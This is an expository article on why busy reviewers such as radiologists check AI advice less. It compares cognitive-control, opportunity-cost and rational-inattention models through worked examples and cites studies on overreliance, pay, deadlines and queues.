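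The mazes made the AI's advice unusually easy to check. A route through a wall proves that the AI is wrong, whereas the heat map on the radiologist's screen shows her where to look, but she still has to judge whether the finding is real. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also tried a task in which people answered questions about passages of text, but they stopped early because the effects didn't look large. They think the long passages were too easy, since many participants said they had skimmed or searched for key words. That explanation is reasonable, but they found support for the theory on a task they chose after an earlier one had given disappointing results.

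### Higher stakes and different answers

In the study of pay, 114 people solved large mazes, earning 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. The odds of accepting one were roughly 2.5 times lower, if the figures are log-odds. In the formula, a larger bonus raises V, so a person should exert more control.

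But Vasconcelos and colleagues measured which suggestions people accepted, not how they decided. Someone who wanted the 50 cents could have followed the drawn route, solved the maze alone, or trusted the AI less. All three would reduce overreliance, but only the first is checking. General distrust would also have led people to reject more correct suggestions, but the comparison of bonuses covers only incorrect ones, so it can't show whether this happened. The evidence on the drawn route is better in this respect, because total accuracy on the large mazes was higher when the route was drawn, so people weren't just rejecting more suggestions of every kind.

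Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied the stakes in three experiments with 2,508 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong. When money was at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and "I don't know" earned nothing.

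In two of the experiments, participants could choose whether to ask the AI. The stakes reduced their requests from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in one experiment, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in the other. Their share of right answers rose from 10% to 17% and from 11% to 16%, respectively. In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically, and the stakes raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%. That was still about half the 27% that people achieved without AI.

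In the second and third experiments, the stakes didn't improve accuracy among people without AI, so money alone did not make them better at recalling or finding the answers. In the first experiment, their accuracy rose from 28% to 33%. The most likely explanation for most of the gain among people with AI is that they disregarded its advice more often. When the advice appeared automatically, the stakes reduced wrong answers from about 92% to 79%. Roughly half of that fall came from people answering "I don't know", which rose from 1% to 7% of responses.

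Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether participants verified the advice elsewhere. The AI's answers were brief and gave little evidence, so checking them would have meant searching memory or the internet. Because the AI was nearly always wrong, someone who distrusted all its advice would have done as well as someone who could spot its errors. With an AI as accurate as the one in the mazes, the same distrust would mostly lead to underreliance.

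Higher stakes measurably changed people's answers in both sets of experiments. They may also have led people to check more, but that is an inference.

The formula suggests one reason the stakes had only a limited effect on people with AI advice. In the first of these experiments, people with access to the AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. If we treat that rating as a probability, they expected to gain 4.7 cents by answering and nothing by saying "I don't know". This belief was badly mistaken, but it gave them little reason to decline to answer. A larger bonus makes checking more worthwhile only to the extent that a person thinks the AI could be wrong.

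### Where the two theories part

Both theories can explain why a radiologist checks less when other work becomes more valuable. In the opportunity-cost model, the cost of checking has gone up. In the theory of Shenhav and colleagues, the cost can stay the same, because people also compare control signals for different tasks. For example, she answers the phone if that has a higher expected value than checking. We can't tell which theory is right if we see only that checking fell as the list grew.

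The theories define the cost of control differently. Shenhav and colleagues treat it as intrinsic to control and rising with intensity, regardless of what else the person could be doing. In the 2013 opportunity-cost model from Kurzban and colleagues, the cost comes from what the same attention could achieve elsewhere. Suppose the radiologist keeps reading while the phone rings with a call she wants to take. The opportunity-cost model implies that the reading should now feel more effortful. Nothing in the formula for the expected value of control implies that the strain would change, though she may be more tempted to stop.

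Shenhav and colleagues support the idea that control has an intrinsic cost by citing experiments in which people avoided tasks that demanded it, even when this meant delaying a goal or giving up a reward. These experiments show that people will accept delays or lose rewards to avoid control, but not why. A participant might dislike concentrating, or she might want her mind free for something more pleasant.

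The maze studies leave the same ambiguity. Most of them paid people a flat $4 for about 20 minutes' work, so anyone who accepted every suggestion could finish sooner and do something else. A drawn route saved them time as well as mental effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues count both as costs. Their results are good evidence that people respond to the costs of engaging with a task, but they don't show how much of the cost was intrinsic.

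Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) argue in *The Effort Paradox* that effort can add value as well as being a cost, and that people sometimes choose an option because it takes effort. A few of the maze participants said they enjoyed the task. A theory with an intrinsic cost can include this enjoyment as a benefit of the activity, much as Kurzban and colleagues can count the pleasure of chess. But k then becomes harder to measure, because an experimenter sees only the cost minus the enjoyment.

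### One cost with two parts

The theories are compatible if opportunity cost is one part of the cost of control. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Control* (2021) describes a simple link between them, in which a cost of mental effort is one way for a person to account for opportunity cost when deciding what to do.

In the earlier example, we can write the combined cost as

C = k × u² + o × u,

where o is what a full unit of attention would be worth elsewhere. The best intensity then becomes

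u = (V × e − o) / 2k,

or zero if the result is negative. With V at 10, e at 0.4 and k at 4, the radiologist concentrates at half strength when nothing else is worth doing. If o rises to 2, she drops to quarter strength, and at 4 she stops checking.

If k is zero, this version of the formula implies that she gives the scan her full attention when V × e is greater than o, and none when it is smaller. People do give tasks partial attention, but that doesn't prove that k is above zero, because the first few seconds of a daydream may be worth more than the next few. She would then do best to divide her attention even without an intrinsic cost.

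The combined formula also must not count the alternative twice. Suppose checking AI advice is worth 10 points to a professional and taking a call is worth 7, so she should check. If she subtracts the 7 as an opportunity cost and then compares the remaining 3 with the call's 7, she will wrongly take the call. She can subtract the opportunity cost or compare the two values directly, but she shouldn't do both.

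Kurzban and colleagues start from the premise that people can do only a few demanding tasks at once. Musslick and Cohen, in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, attribute this limit to different tasks sharing representations, the patterns by which the brain encodes information. For example, if reading a patient's history and listening to a colleague rely on the same representations of language, the two tasks will interfere with each other when done together.

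Musslick and Cohen list a second limit that needs explaining, on how intensely people can focus on a single task. This limit might create an intrinsic cost, since it applies even when someone has only one task to do. But if intense focus makes it harder to switch to the next task, even this cost comes from the other tasks they might need to do.

According to *Toward a Rational and Mechanistic Account of Mental Effort* (2017), a later review with Shenhav as first author, most researchers agree that mental effort is unpleasant and stems from a limited capacity for control. But they don't yet know what produces the limits, or why the limits make control feel costly.

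Even someone who accepts the combined formula can dispute how large k is, whether any cost would remain if o were zero, and how quickly o changes. People might dislike hard thinking even when they have nothing better to do, because their attention has usually had good alternative uses. Such a dislike would come from opportunity costs but behave like an intrinsic cost, because it would persist in an empty room and would not grow when the phone rang. Finding a cost in an empty room would therefore not show whether it was intrinsic or came from past opportunity costs. For predicting how much a radiologist checks AI advice on a busy day, though, the cost's origin matters less than whether it rises and falls with her other work.

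## Limited capacity and the price of information

Kurzban et al. and Shenhav et al. both describe a person who could check AI advice properly if checking were worth enough to her, but a radiologist who is on the phone may be unable to, however much the check is worth.

### Tasks that use the same channel

The simplest account of such a limit is that people have one pool of attention for everything. As *A multidisciplinary approach of workload assessment in real-job situations* describes it, a demanding task uses up the pool, leaves less room for other work of any kind, and performance breaks down. The psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed that people have several pools, and that two tasks interfere to the extent that they need the same ones. His multiple-resource theory sorts the demands of a task in four ways:

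- by stage (perceiving and thinking, or choosing and carrying out a response)
- by code (spatial or verbal)
- by sense (sight or hearing)
- by type of vision (focal vision for detail, or ambient vision for the surroundings)

According to *Effects of verbal tasks on driving simulator performance*, the theory predicts that performance worsens as two tasks share more of these demands. Spoken words should disturb a visual task about locations less than sounds that also convey location would.

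If so, a phone call should interfere less with the radiologist's work than a chat message, because reading the message and searching the scan both require focal vision. A caller who asks exactly where a nodule is should interfere more than one who asks about next week's rota. These predictions come from the theory, and experiments that add a concurrent task to AI-assisted decisions can test them.

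The rota call can still interfere with checking tags, even though the two tasks use separate channels. *Sensory modality and information domain contribute jointly to dual-task interference* sets out a version of the theory in which tasks draw on a general pool of attention as well as specialised ones. Judging whether a tag is right and thinking of a reply to a colleague probably both need the general pool. If they do, a call would interfere more with judging a suspicious patch than with finding it.

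It is hard to prove that a limited pool causes the interference. *Atypical resource allocation may contribute to many aspects of autism* notes two other explanations. The output of one task can interfere with the other, as when someone hears "left" while looking for something on the right. People may also switch between tasks instead of doing them at the same time. In that case, a radiologist still has her full capacity whenever she is looking at the scan.

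A limit on doing two things at once also doesn't determine which of them a person gives up. If the call can wait, the radiologist can choose to let it ring, which is the kind of choice the opportunity-cost model describes. The capacity explanation makes a different prediction only when she can't drop the other task. A bonus for accurate readings may persuade her to end a call, but it shouldn't improve her accuracy much while she has to stay on the line.

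### Fatigue as a shrinking budget

Capacity might also decline during a shift. Wiehler and colleagues (2022) and Pessiglione and colleagues (2025) have proposed a metabolic account of mental fatigue, which links it to chemical changes in the brain during hard thinking.

Christie and Schrater (2015) propose an account of this kind in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources*, in which the brain holds back activity to conserve a limited reserve before it runs out. They suggest that the reserve is glycogen, a stored form of sugar, in the brain's astrocytes (cells that support neurons). They argue that their model explains why rewards still affect effort and why thinking suffers when blood sugar is very low. On this model, a tired radiologist's reserve is low but not empty, so a large enough bonus should get them to check again.

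Some chemical evidence fits the idea that metabolism affects willingness to think hard. *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex* reports that people with more lactate and aspartate in one part of the frontal cortex were more averse to mental effort, while effort was highest at middling levels of glutamate. These are differences between people, so they don't show that the levels change over a working day or that they cause the reluctance.

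If metabolism makes control harder but not impossible, its effect belongs in the cost-benefit formula as an intrinsic effort cost, k, that rises during the shift. Economists have treated limited attention similarly, by putting a price on information.

### Buying information

Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." Christopher Sims turned the idea into a mathematical theory, called rational inattention, in 2003. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt explain in *Rational Inattention* (2021) that the theory's main assumption is that people can get any information, but processing it takes some of their limited attention. People therefore choose what to learn and how precisely, which gives them some choice over which mistakes they make.

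The theory needs a measure of how much a person learns. Suppose she thinks that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" with probability μ. The usual measure of her uncertainty is entropy,

H(μ) = −μ ln μ − (1 − μ) ln(1 − μ),

with the nat as its unit. At even odds her uncertainty is 0.69 nats, so she gains 0.69 nats of information by seeing how a fair coin landed. If she only becomes 90% sure of the answer, 0.33 nats of uncertainty remain and she has gained 0.37.

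Maćkowiak and colleagues charge her a price for each unit. Her cost is

cost = λ × expected reduction in uncertainty,

where λ is the information cost, the price of reducing uncertainty by one unit. She chooses what to learn so that the expected value of her decision, minus this cost, is as high as possible.

Sims's 2003 model had a fixed limit on information instead of a price, and people respond to rewards differently under the two. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, a right answer earns 1 point, and the radiologist can take in at most 0.1 nats. She can be right at most 72% of the time. She would also be right 72% of the time with no limit but a price of 1.06 points per nat. If the reward rises to 2 points, her accuracy stays at 72% under the limit, but at the same price per nat she takes in more information and is right 87% of the time.

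### A busy reviewer with an accurate machine

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, used rational inattention to study what happens when a machine supplies part of the information without any mental effort on the person's part. They proved that the machine's input improves overall accuracy but can make some kinds of error more common. It can also make the person work harder, which happens when she is most constrained, "for instance, because of time pressure or multitasking". These are mathematical results about an ideal decision-maker, and the study did not measure anyone's effort.

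Suppose the radiologist has to decide whether each patient can safely have a treatment. The treatment is safe only if both the scan and the patient's history are in order. The software reads the scan without error, but only she can read the history. The scan is in order for 60% of patients, and both the scan and the history are in order for 30%. She gets 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one.

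In the solution that Boyacı and colleagues derive, λ determines how sure she wants to be before she answers:

c = e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1).

The confidence she wants to reach, c, is 62% at λ = 2 and 88% at λ = 0.5. If she is already surer than c, she answers without looking. Otherwise she looks until she is c sure.

The busy case is λ = 2. Without the software, she starts out 70% sure that the treatment is unsafe. That is more than 62%, so she refuses every patient without reading anything and is right 70% of the time.

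With the software, she learns immediately that 40% of patients have a scan that rules out the treatment, and she correctly declines to treat them. For the other 60%, the chance that treatment is safe rises from 30% to 50%. She is less sure than she wants to be, so she reads enough of the history to become 62% sure. Her accuracy over all patients is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.622, or about 0.77.

The table gives the results for both values of λ. The accuracy and error figures are shares of all patients. Effort is the average information she gathers per patient, including those she doesn't need to think about.

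| | λ = 2, alone | λ = 2, with software | λ = 0.5, alone | λ = 0.5, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.700 | 0.773 | 0.881 | 0.928 |
| Unsafe treatments approved (false positives) | 0 | 0.113 | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| Safe treatments refused (false negatives) | 0.300 | 0.113 | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| Effort (nats) | 0 | 0.018 | 0.246 | 0.197 |

In the busy case, false positives rise from none to 11% of patients because she now approves some treatments, where before she refused them all. She also refuses far fewer safe treatments, so she makes fewer errors in total. But the total is the wrong measure if approving an unsafe treatment is much worse than refusing a safe one.

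The answer also changes if she takes that difference into account. Suppose correctly refusing an unsafe treatment is worth 3 points and correctly approving a safe one is still worth 1. At λ = 2, she then refuses treatment for every patient with or without the software, so her accuracy stays at 0.70. The software "always improves" accuracy only in the sense that it never lowers it.

The software reduces her effort at λ = 0.5, where she would otherwise read about every patient, because it settles 40% of the cases for her. At λ = 2 she would otherwise read nothing, so the software increases her effort by giving her a reason to start. With these figures, it raises her effort whenever λ is above about 0.69.

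Even with the software, the reviewer gathers less than a tenth as much information per patient when she is busy as when she has time (0.018 nats versus 0.197). The result of Boyacı and colleagues compares the same busy person with and without a machine, so an experiment that gave everyone AI advice and varied only how busy they were could not test it.

### What λ measures

Nothing in the mathematics fixes where the price comes from. One possibility is that gathering information takes time that the radiologist could use elsewhere. If she needs m minutes to remove one nat of uncertainty, and a minute is worth the average reward rate R, then

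λ = R × m.

Suppose m is 2 minutes. If a minute is worth 0.25 points, λ is 0.5, and if it is worth 1 point, λ is 2. A fourfold increase in the value of her other work would move her from the unhurried case to the busy one. This is why λ can stand for the opportunity cost of attention. The calculation is close to Keramati and colleagues' rule for when an animal should stop and think.

But λ can also rise when nothing else has become more valuable. If noise or interruptions double the time she needs to understand a patient's history, m doubles and so does λ. An intrinsic effort cost would add to the price of each nat even if R were zero. A researcher who estimates λ from people's choices therefore can't tell from the estimate alone which of these factors raised it.

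A deadline resembles Sims's fixed limit more than a price on information. If no other work is waiting, a professional gives up little by using each minute before the deadline, but she can't use any time after it. Both a limit and a price lead her to answer with less certainty, but under a deadline, raising the stakes helps only if she had time left to use.

The theory also assigns the same price to a nat of information from any source. According to Wickens's theory, a chat message should interfere more with learning from the scan than with learning from something she hears, so the two sources would need different prices.

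### When the machine can be wrong

In the main model of Boyacı and colleagues, the software is always right about the scan, so the radiologist has no reason to check its findings. All her effort, including the extra effort in the busy case, goes into the patient's history, which the software can't read.

In an appendix, Boyacı and colleagues extend the model to machines that make mistakes. They assume that the person knows how often the machine errs in each direction. She combines its answer with what she already believed, then decides how much more to find out. This is closer to checking AI advice, because she can now discover that the advice was wrong.

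Suppose a question starts at even odds and an AI answers it correctly 90% of the time. At λ = 0.5 the radiologist wants to be 88% sure. The AI's answer alone makes her 90% sure, so she accepts it unchecked. She is right slightly more often than she would be alone and does no work, but she accepts every wrong recommendation.

At λ = 0.4 she wants to be about 92% sure, so she looks a little further. She gathers 0.06 nats of information on average, compared with 0.42 without the AI. She is right 92% of the time with or without the AI, so it saves her effort but doesn't make her more accurate. She still accepts about 74% of its wrong recommendations, since she looks just long enough to catch the most obvious ones.

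With an AI that is right 80% of the time, she would accept everything unchecked only if λ were above 0.72. At 95% accuracy, the threshold would fall to 0.34. Like the formula for the expected value of control, the model implies that people will check a more accurate system less.

The calculations also show how much depends on knowing the AI's accuracy. If the radiologist thinks an AI is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 60%, then at λ = 0.5 she still accepts all its answers and is right only 60% of the time. Alone, she would have been right 88% of the time. The film questions that Marcoccia and colleagues used suggest that people can be this badly mistaken.

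The appendix includes a measure of trust, but it runs only from ignoring the machine to believing it fully. It covers people who underrate a good machine and leaves out those who overrate a bad one.

### Accurate advice that makes decisions worse

Even someone who knows exactly how reliable an AI is can make worse decisions with its advice. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) show this in *Does AI Help or Harm?* with a model in which a person receives possibly imperfect advice, then decides how much effort to put into gathering more information. They judge the final decision separately from that effort. A hospital or a patient might judge a doctor's decision the same way, since the doctor is the one who makes the effort.

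Chen and colleagues prove that when a question has only two possible answers, advice never makes decisions worse on average. Their result holds for any set of actions, any payoffs and a broad class of information costs, so it includes the guarantee from Boyacı and colleagues as a special case. With three or more possible answers, advice can make decisions worse on average.

Their simplest example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. The patient has a 30% chance of a low-risk condition, for which treatment is worth 1 point, a 60% chance of a condition that treatment makes worse, for which it is worth −3 points, and a 10% chance of a severe condition, for which it is worth 3 points. Not treating is worth 0 points whichever condition the patient has. Each nat of information subtracts 1 point.

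Without AI, the doctor investigates before she decides. Based on Chen and colleagues' figures, she treats about 86% of severe cases, 44% of low-risk cases and 1% of the patients whom treatment would harm. Her decisions are worth 0.364 points on average. Subtracting 0.244 for the information leaves 0.120.

Now an AI tells her, without error, whether the condition is severe. If it is, she treats the patient. If it isn't, treatment is twice as likely to harm the patient as to help, and the most she could gain is the 1 point from treating a low-risk case. Investigating further is no longer worth the effort, so she stops there and treats nobody else, missing every low-risk case. Her decisions are now worth 0.300 points, about 18% less than before.

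The doctor herself is better off, because she keeps the full 0.300 points and spends nothing on information. If the hospital asked her whether the AI helped, she could truthfully say yes. The AI made no mistakes, and she used its advice in the way best for her. The loss comes from investigation she no longer does, so a hospital that recorded only the AI's accuracy could overlook it. Chen and colleagues recommend also recording what people look up, test or verify after receiving advice.

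A more informative AI can lead to worse decisions than a less informative one. Suppose the software reports whether the condition is severe for only some patients. As the hospital gradually extends this to everyone, the average value of decisions falls from 0.364 to 0.300. If the software then identifies all three conditions for a growing share of patients, the value rises, eventually reaching 0.600, the maximum possible.

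Advice can also shift attention to the wrong distinctions. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a doctor sorts patients into three serious categories, each worth 30 points if she is right, and a routine one worth 5. Without advice, she concentrates on telling the serious categories apart. When an AI makes the routine category more likely, she starts to consider it too and gives the others less attention. The loss is small, about 0.6%. Under the entropy-based cost, this kind of sorting problem can produce a loss only with unequal stakes and at least four categories.

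Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, points out that using an AI's probabilities can take mental effort, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that taking in the advice requires none. Suppose that missing a tumour is 19 times as bad as raising a false alarm. The radiologist should then act on any probability of 5% or more, because 1 / (1 + 19) = 0.05. She could compare every probability with that threshold herself, or the designers could build the threshold into the software and show her only a flag. Gans argues that designers should usually preserve the probabilities, because they keep information that someone might need for a different purpose. He makes an exception when using them is too burdensome, as it may be for a busy radiologist.

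Chen and colleagues extend their model so that interpreting the AI's output also takes effort, and find that reducing this effort can make the final decision worse. Someone who can take in the advice at a glance may stop investigating, when advice that was harder to interpret might have left her uncertain enough to continue. Whether the flag improves on the probabilities therefore depends partly on what the radiologist would have looked at next.

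## What each account predicts for a busy reviewer

One rule can express all three explanations of why a busy reviewer might check less, with a different quantity changing in each.

### A rule for checking

Imagine that the radiologist has one of the AI's findings in front of her and must either check it or accept it. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, and L the loss if she misses it. On average, a check saves her p × d × L. If it takes t minutes, it costs her R × t in other work, plus any intrinsic effort cost, k. She should check when

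p × d × L > R × t + k.

This rule is derived from the theories, not measured, and the radiologist's figures are hypothetical. R rises when other work gains value, k is above zero when checking is unpleasant in itself, even if nothing else is waiting, and d falls when capacity runs short.

The closest published model is in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026). In it, a worker can do a task herself, hand it to an AI and accept the output, or hand it over and verify the output. The value of verifying is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance of catching the error, times the value of catching it, minus the cost of verification. This matches the rule above, except that the model doesn't split the cost into time and effort.

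They are also more careful about what a caught error is worth. The worker has to spend effort redoing the task, and she may get it wrong too. In their main example, a success is worth 14 points more to her than a failure, but she succeeds only 75% of the time. If the effort of redoing the task subtracts 2.5 points, catching an error is worth 8 points (0.75 × 14 − 2.5), not 14. So L should be the gain from catching an error rather than missing it, after accounting for the effort of redoing the task and the chance of failing.

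### Three findings on one screen

In this example, a radiologist has three findings from the software to review, and a check catches 80% of the errors in each. Finding A is ordinary. Finding B is more serious, but checking it requires comparing several old scans. Finding C is a kind the software rarely gets wrong.

| Finding | p | L | Minutes (t) | Gain from checking | Gain per minute | R = 1, k = 0 | R = 3, k = 0 | R = 0, k = 1 |
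|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 100 | 2 | 4 | 2 | check | accept | check |
| B | 0.05 | 500 | 5 | 20 | 4 | check | check | check |
| C | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | accept | accept | accept |

If only time counts against checking, the reviewer checks A and B on a quiet day and only B on a busy one. If only effort counts against checking, at a fixed 1 point per check, she checks both however long the queue is.

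Now suppose that a phone call cuts d from 0.8 to 0.3, while k stays at 1 and time has no price. Checking A is still worth 1.5 points, so she still does it. But of the 50 wrong findings in every 1,000 like A, she now catches 15 instead of 40, and a count of her checks would not show the drop.

Her behaviour also depends on whether she notices the drop. With R at 1 and no effort cost, checking A means giving up 2 points, so a radiologist who knew she was catching only 30% of errors would stop checking it. One who didn't know would keep checking, even though each check now gained her fewer than 2 points on average. Lost capacity can therefore reduce the number of checks as well as their quality.

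Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes (2020), in *Gatekeeping under Congestion*, analysed more than 350,000 visits to an emergency department and found that doctors made more mistakes about whom to admit when the department was congested. The doctors might have investigated less, or investigated as much as usual and noticed less, and error counts alone can't show which. The study wasn't about AI advice, but error counts would be ambiguous in the same way for busy professionals checking it.

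A detection rate of 80% may be too high. Huang and colleagues applied their model to data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases. With AI, the clinician matched them in 39.5%, and the AI alone did so in 36.8%. From this, they inferred that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. At that rate, checking A is worth less than half a point and checking B about 2.3 points, so with R at 1 neither is worth the time. The 9% is very uncertain, though, because the gap between 36.8% and 39.5% is one case out of 38. Huang and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a test.

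The rule also ignores the chance that a check introduces an error. If the radiologist wrongly overturns 2% of the correct findings she checks, and each mistake loses her 100 points, checking A loses her 1.9 points on average, which cuts the gain from 4 points to 2.1. For C the loss is larger than the gain, so she would do better to accept C unchecked even with unlimited time.

### Where the predictions differ

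The table shows what should happen if only one of the three quantities matters. All of it is derivation.

| Change or measure | Only the price of time matters (R) | Only a fixed effort cost matters (k) | Only capacity matters (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting work becomes more valuable | Fewer checks | No change | No change |
| Waiting work becomes harder but no more valuable | As many checks, or more | No change | No change, unless she has to think about it while checking |
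| Errors caught in a check of a given length, on a busy day | Same | Same | Fewer |
| Checks that suffer first | Those with the least gain per minute | Those with the least total gain | Those that need the same mental processes as the other task |
| Pay and losses double on all work | No change | More checks | No change |

Lengthening the queue may add both value and difficulty, so an experimenter needs to vary them separately. If the waiting cases get harder and take twice as long for the same credit, each minute spent on them earns half as much. R falls, and the radiologist should check the current finding more. A theory in which she saves a limited reserve for later would predict less checking, since she has more hard work ahead.

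Comparing how often people check with how well they check is less simple than it sounds, because a person can shorten a check instead of skipping it. Detection might rise with time as

d = 1 − e^(−0.8t),

a shape that Huang and colleagues also use for verification effort. Two minutes then catch 80% of errors, as before. If the radiologist can stop whenever she likes, her best check of A lasts about 1.7 minutes when R is 1 and catches 75% of errors. When R is 3, it lasts about 22 seconds and catches 25%. So a higher price of time can produce poor checks in someone whose capacity is intact. To find lost capacity, a researcher has to compare checks of the same length.

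The reviewer drops the checks on findings A, B and C in the same order, C first and B last, whether the value of her time or the effort cost rises. The two accounts differ once we add a fourth finding, D, whose check takes half a minute and gains 3 points, a rate of 6 points a minute. If the value of her time, R, rises to 5 points a minute, she drops B, because that check takes time worth 25 points and gains only 20, but she keeps D. If R is zero and the effort cost, k, rises to 4, perhaps because she is tired, she drops D and keeps B. To distinguish the accounts, an experiment therefore needs some checks that are quick and minor and others that are slow and important.

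This test works only if k is the same for every check, however long the check takes. If the intrinsic cost instead builds up with each minute of concentration, its rate per minute adds to R, and both explanations predict that she drops the checks with the least gain per minute.

Doubling all the stakes avoids that problem. With R at 3 and k at 0, checking finding A gains her 4 points and loses her 6. After doubling, it gains her 8 and loses her 12, so she still accepts the finding without checking. With R at 1 and k at 3, checking gains her 4 and loses her 5. After doubling, it gains her 8 and loses her only 7, because her dislike of the work hasn't doubled, so she starts to check.

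The result is clear only if paid work is her best alternative. A pay rise doesn't make a daydream worth more, so someone who would otherwise be daydreaming should also check more, even with k at zero. If her mind estimates R from past rewards, the estimate will lag behind the new pay. With k at zero, a radiologist whose estimate of R was still 3 would weigh a gain of 8 against an opportunity cost of 6, and would check A until her estimate passed 4.

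The columns of the table stand for quantities, not whole theories. Expected value of control theory also allows for people comparing tasks, so it too can predict fewer checks when the waiting work becomes more valuable. Felt effort is the better test in that case, because only the model from Kurzban and colleagues implies that a check feels more strenuous when something better is waiting.

The rule also predicts sudden changes. If every check of A takes two minutes, she checks all such findings at R = 1.9 and none at R = 2.1. Huang and colleagues similarly prove that a tiny difference in verification skill can separate a worker who verifies from one who doesn't. The change becomes more gradual when they average over tasks of varying difficulty, and a radiologist with a mixed list should likewise cut back on checking gradually.

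### What sets the price of a minute

A deadline can make time valuable even when no other work is waiting. If the radiologist has ten findings of each kind, A, B and C, checking them all would take 80 minutes. With 90 minutes she can check everything, and an extra minute is worth nothing. With 60 minutes she should check all ten Bs and five of the As. Two more minutes would let her check another A and gain 4 points, so an extra minute is worth 2 points. With 40 minutes she has time for only eight Bs, and an extra minute is worth 4 points.

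A busy reviewer drops the same checks under a deadline as under a long queue, but only the queue gives her a reason to finish early.

*Inferences under time pressure* (2008) compared the two kinds of pressure in people who searched for information on a computer before making a judgement. The experimenters either made slowness costly or limited the time for each choice. Under high pressure of either kind, a simple rule predicted people's answers best: go by the most important piece of information that separates the options. Under low pressure, a rule that weighed all the information predicted them better. The study didn't test AI advice, but its measured results suggest that a researcher can't tell from a hurried decision which kind of pressure produced it.

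How much a queue raises R, the points lost per minute of checking, depends on whose losses count. A longer queue of routine scans hardly changes the value of the radiologist's next scan, but each extra minute of checking also delays every waiting patient. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013) built a model around such delays in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*. In a much simplified version, each waiting patient loses 0.05 points a minute, so R is 1 with 20 patients waiting and 3 with 60. When R is 3, she stops checking A.

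In the model, a person runs imperfect tests one after another and keeps testing while her confidence in a diagnosis lies within a certain range. Under some conditions, that range should narrow as more cases wait and as she runs more tests on the same case. So a busy reviewer who settles for less certainty may be making the best choice under the model.

People in the laboratory respond to queues more weakly than such models recommend. According to *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, they stopped testing too soon when few cases were waiting and too late when many were. Their accuracy was lower and their delays were worse than they could have been. If reviewers of AI advice behave similarly, their checking should fall as the queue grows, but by less than the models predict. A small fall would not by itself be evidence that time has no opportunity cost.

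Instructions to be careful can also conflict with the pressure of a queue. *When time is money* (1996) reports that people generally adapted well when delay was costly, but that under this pressure, those whose goal was accuracy had a lower expected payoff than those whose goal was to save effort. A hospital that tells its radiologists to be more careful without changing their queue might get a similar result.

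People may need practice to learn how much their time is worth. Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer (2016), in *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes*, gave participants a limited session in which right answers gained points and wrong ones lost them. Waiting for more evidence on one decision left less time for the rest. In the model that best fitted their choices, people learned by trial and error how much evidence to require. A radiologist new to a busy shift may therefore check too much or too little at first.

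### When a busy reviewer ignores the AI

A heavier workload doesn't necessarily make people accept more AI advice. The radiologist can also judge a scan alone, and using the advice takes time if she has to read it. Suppose she takes half a minute to judge a scan alone and gets 94 in 100 right. Reading the AI's report takes a minute, and she would get 96 right by following it. If a mistake loses her 100 points, the report gains her 2 points on average for an extra half-minute, so she should use it only when R is below 4 points a minute.

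The prediction reverses with one-click tags. If she can accept a tag in six seconds and the software tags 90 of 100 scans correctly, judging a scan on her own saves her 4 points but takes 24 seconds longer. She should therefore accept the tags unchecked once R is above 10.

Huang and colleagues' model includes workers who do the task alone because they can do it with little effort and are poor at verifying the AI's output. When their time is limited, some of them no longer have time for the task and accept the AI's output unchecked instead. Accepting takes none of a worker's limited time in this model, so the limit can't lead anyone to ignore the AI. It could have that effect only if the advice took time to read.

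The radiologist who told interviewers that too many clicks would mean giving up the tool was describing this kind of choice, though what people say they would do is weaker evidence than a record of what they do on a busy day. Boyacı and colleagues showed mathematically that AI input can increase a busy person's effort, which is another reason not to assume that pressure always leads to acceptance.

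A reviewer who stops reading the advice accepts fewer wrong recommendations, so her overreliance falls, but she also loses the benefit of the right ones. An experimenter who counted only the wrong recommendations she accepted would conclude that the workload had made her more careful.

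## Whether effort falls when time is worth more

If effort depends on the value of other uses of attention, people should concentrate less on a task when their time is worth more. Psychologists have tested this with short laboratory tasks, none of which involved AI advice. In some experiments, they vary how much people can earn per minute, then measure speed and errors. In others, they offer a second activity and also ask people how effortful the first one feels.

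### Pay that rises and falls

Otto and Daw (2019), in *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, ran three experiments with online workers, who had 15 or 20 minutes to answer as many questions as they could. Before each question, participants saw how much a right answer would earn, from 1 to 100 cents. The amount drifted randomly, producing rich and poor stretches. In a rich stretch, lingering over one question delayed the next well-paid one.

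In the first experiment, participants had about half a second to decide which of two squares contained more dots. The second used the Simon task, a standard test of cognitive control. A blue or green circle appears on the left or right of the screen, and participants press the left or right button depending on its colour. If blue means left, a blue circle on the left is easy, but when one appears on the right, participants have to resist pressing the right-hand button. These conflict trials made up a quarter of the total, so participants got used to pressing the button on the circle's side. In the third experiment, participants reported either the colour or the pattern of a box, depending on where it appeared, and half the time they had to switch from one rule to the other.

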